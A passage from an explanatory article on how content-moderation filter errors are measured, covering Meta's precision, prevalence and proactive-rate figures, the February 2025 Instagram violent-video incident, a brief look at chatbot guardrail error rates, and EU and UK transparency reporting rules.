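User adaptation can change which filter is better. In the earlier example, one filter misses 1% of open threats and 50% of coded ones, while the other misses 8% and 30%. When 10% of threats are coded, the first filter misses fewer threats overall. If users learn to evade it and the coded share rises above about 26%, the second filter misses fewer.

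### What platforms do with the scores

A filter can also rank harmful posts correctly without reducing the harm. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a larger successor to *HATEDAY*, covers 540,000 tweets from the same day. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the scores could help reviewers decide which tweets to check first. But five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful ones, though the sample was too small to detect anything but a big difference.

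Twitter may have flagged some of the tweets it left up, so these removal rates don't measure its filter's miss rate. The audit's simulation suggests that staffing was a large part of the problem. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, reviewing the highest-priority tweets shortly after posting would have prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hate. Preventing 80% in English would have cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

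### Filters for chatbots

*HATEDAY* seems to have no equivalent for chatbot filters. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) does report production error rates for a filter that protects AI agents. The filter wrongly blocked less than 1% and wrongly allowed less than 2%. These figures cover only one system, so they can't show which test score would have predicted them. The developers also say the figures don't establish complete protection against attacks spread over several turns or hidden in material the agent reads.

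*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that its chatbot filter had a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 on examples designed to defeat it. The paper cautions against treating these as rates for real traffic, where the filter's recall remains unknown.

### Meta's precision and prevalence figures

Meta publishes more about its enforcement than most companies do, and two of its figures seem to conflict. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), enforcement precision, the share of all removals that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. In December 2024, the company had estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

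Over roughly the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook about tripled. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the company's other reports give a different explanation at almost every step:

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce enforcement mistakes |
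| Second of 2025 | increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labeled the samples |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

Neither figure measures how many violations Meta missed. Meta plausibly gained precision by letting more violations through in early 2025, when it raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some of them off and began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

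Precision doesn't count the violating posts that a filter misses. If Meta removes 1,000 posts and 910 of them break the rules, its precision is 91% whether it left up 100 other violating posts or 10,000.

Prevalence includes misses but mixes them with other things. Leaving aside views that a post gets before its removal, it is roughly:

prevalence = share of posts that violate × share of those left up × (average views of a violating post left up / average views of any post)

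A war could triple the first factor, and a change to the recommendation system could triple the third, without any change in the filter's miss rate, which affects only the second. Human reviewers and user reports also affect the second factor. The measurement can change too, as it did in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed much of the increase to reviewers labeling samples differently. In March 2026 the company announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence, so world events may not fully explain the latest increase either.

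The most informative quarters are those in which Meta said its own systems caused the change. In the second quarter of 2025, it attributed the whole increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and in the fourth, it attributed a fall of about a fifth to changes in detection. These statements suggest that filter settings affect how much violent content people see, but they come from the company and don't separate the filter's effect from other causes. Prevalence also stayed about level in most other categories after Meta's changes in early 2025, so some of the systems it switched off may have been preventing few views of harmful content.

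Meta's counts of mistakes need the same caution. Meta said it halved enforcement mistakes in the United States between late 2024 and early 2025, and later said it had cut them by more than 75%. A company that removes half as much will make half as many mistakes even if its precision doesn't improve. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that Meta hadn't explained how it calculated the first figure, and that removals of hateful content on Facebook had fallen to their lowest level since 2018.

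### The proactive rate

Meta also reports how much of the content it acted on it found before any user reported it. This is often called the proactive rate:

proactive rate = items acted on before a user report / all items acted on

A filter can have a high proactive rate and low recall, because the rate's denominator leaves out every violation that Meta never acted on. Filter A in the two-filter example catches 40 of the 100 threats. If users report six of the other 60 and the platform removes them, the proactive rate is 40/46, or 87%. If nobody reports anything, the rate rises to 100%, although 60 threats are still up.

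Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% covers only ads that Meta removed, so it doesn't show how many scam ads stayed online. In the first quarter of 2025, this proactive rate fell across a range of policy areas, which Meta partly attributed to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Meta had decided to wait for user reports on less severe violations, which would be expected to lower the rate somewhat, so the decline doesn't show how many more violations went unnoticed.

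### The Instagram flood of February 2025

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world suddenly saw large numbers of videos of people being hurt or killed in Reels, the app's short-video feed. Meta apologized the next day for recommending the videos by mistake but didn't explain the error. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* describes videos that carried a "sensitive content" label. Instagram's systems had therefore flagged at least some of the videos, and those don't count as misses by the filter even though the recommendation system showed them to users.

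The flood is barely visible in Meta's published figures. Its report for that quarter lists two increases in prevalence, both on Facebook. One reason may be that a single bad day has little effect on a quarterly average. If prevalence were ten times its normal level on one day out of 90, the average would rise by only 10%. Another reason may be that prevalence counts only violating content, and Instagram tells users that videos behind these warning screens don't break its rules.

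CBS News found real misses as well. It looked at about 40 accounts with many flagged videos and often found nearly identical videos without a warning. One account posted two videos on the same day of people thrown through the air in car crashes, and Instagram put a warning on only one of them. The reporters also found more than 300 accounts that Instagram had recommended despite earlier flags, so a better filter would have solved only part of the problem.

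### What the EU and the UK require

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, which is useful because filters vary so much between languages. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) adds a standard template for reporting accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", with separate rows for each moderation system.

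Recall therefore covers misses in principle. But the template has no set method for finding violations that platforms left up, only a request that they describe their own. The miss rate appears by name only in a list of indicators that platforms may choose to discuss. The template also includes a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of views. Platforms don't have to break down any of these accuracy figures by severity.

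The first reports to use the template came out in early 2026, and their recall figures are hard to interpret. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that most platforms reported nearly perfect accuracy, precision and recall. YouTube reported recall near zero for content from users and near 100% for ads. Recall was comparatively low for Facebook and, to a lesser extent, Instagram.

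The platforms may have calculated different things, since it is unlikely that YouTube's filters miss nearly everything while most competitors' filters miss almost nothing. A platform that looked only at content its system had removed would always get a recall of 100%, because the system had flagged all of it. A platform that divided automated removals by an estimate of all violations would get a much lower figure, but a better measure of what its filter misses. A regulator who compared the published figures could penalize the more honest company.

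The UK has left more to its regulator, Ofcom. Under Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on transparency reporting, only services on an official register must publish reports, and Ofcom will tell each one what to include. Ofcom's *Nowhere to hide for tech firms on online safety* lists examples, including how common illegal content is on a service and how many users have come across it. A filter's miss rate is not among the examples, but Ofcom could still ask for it. The first reports are due in 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*.

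Ofcom may order a service to use tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content, and the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) sets separate standards for these tools. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favored accreditation through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing in its advice on those standards. Auditors can check how a developer measured a tool's misses, but an independent test could also find misses on content outside the developer's test set.
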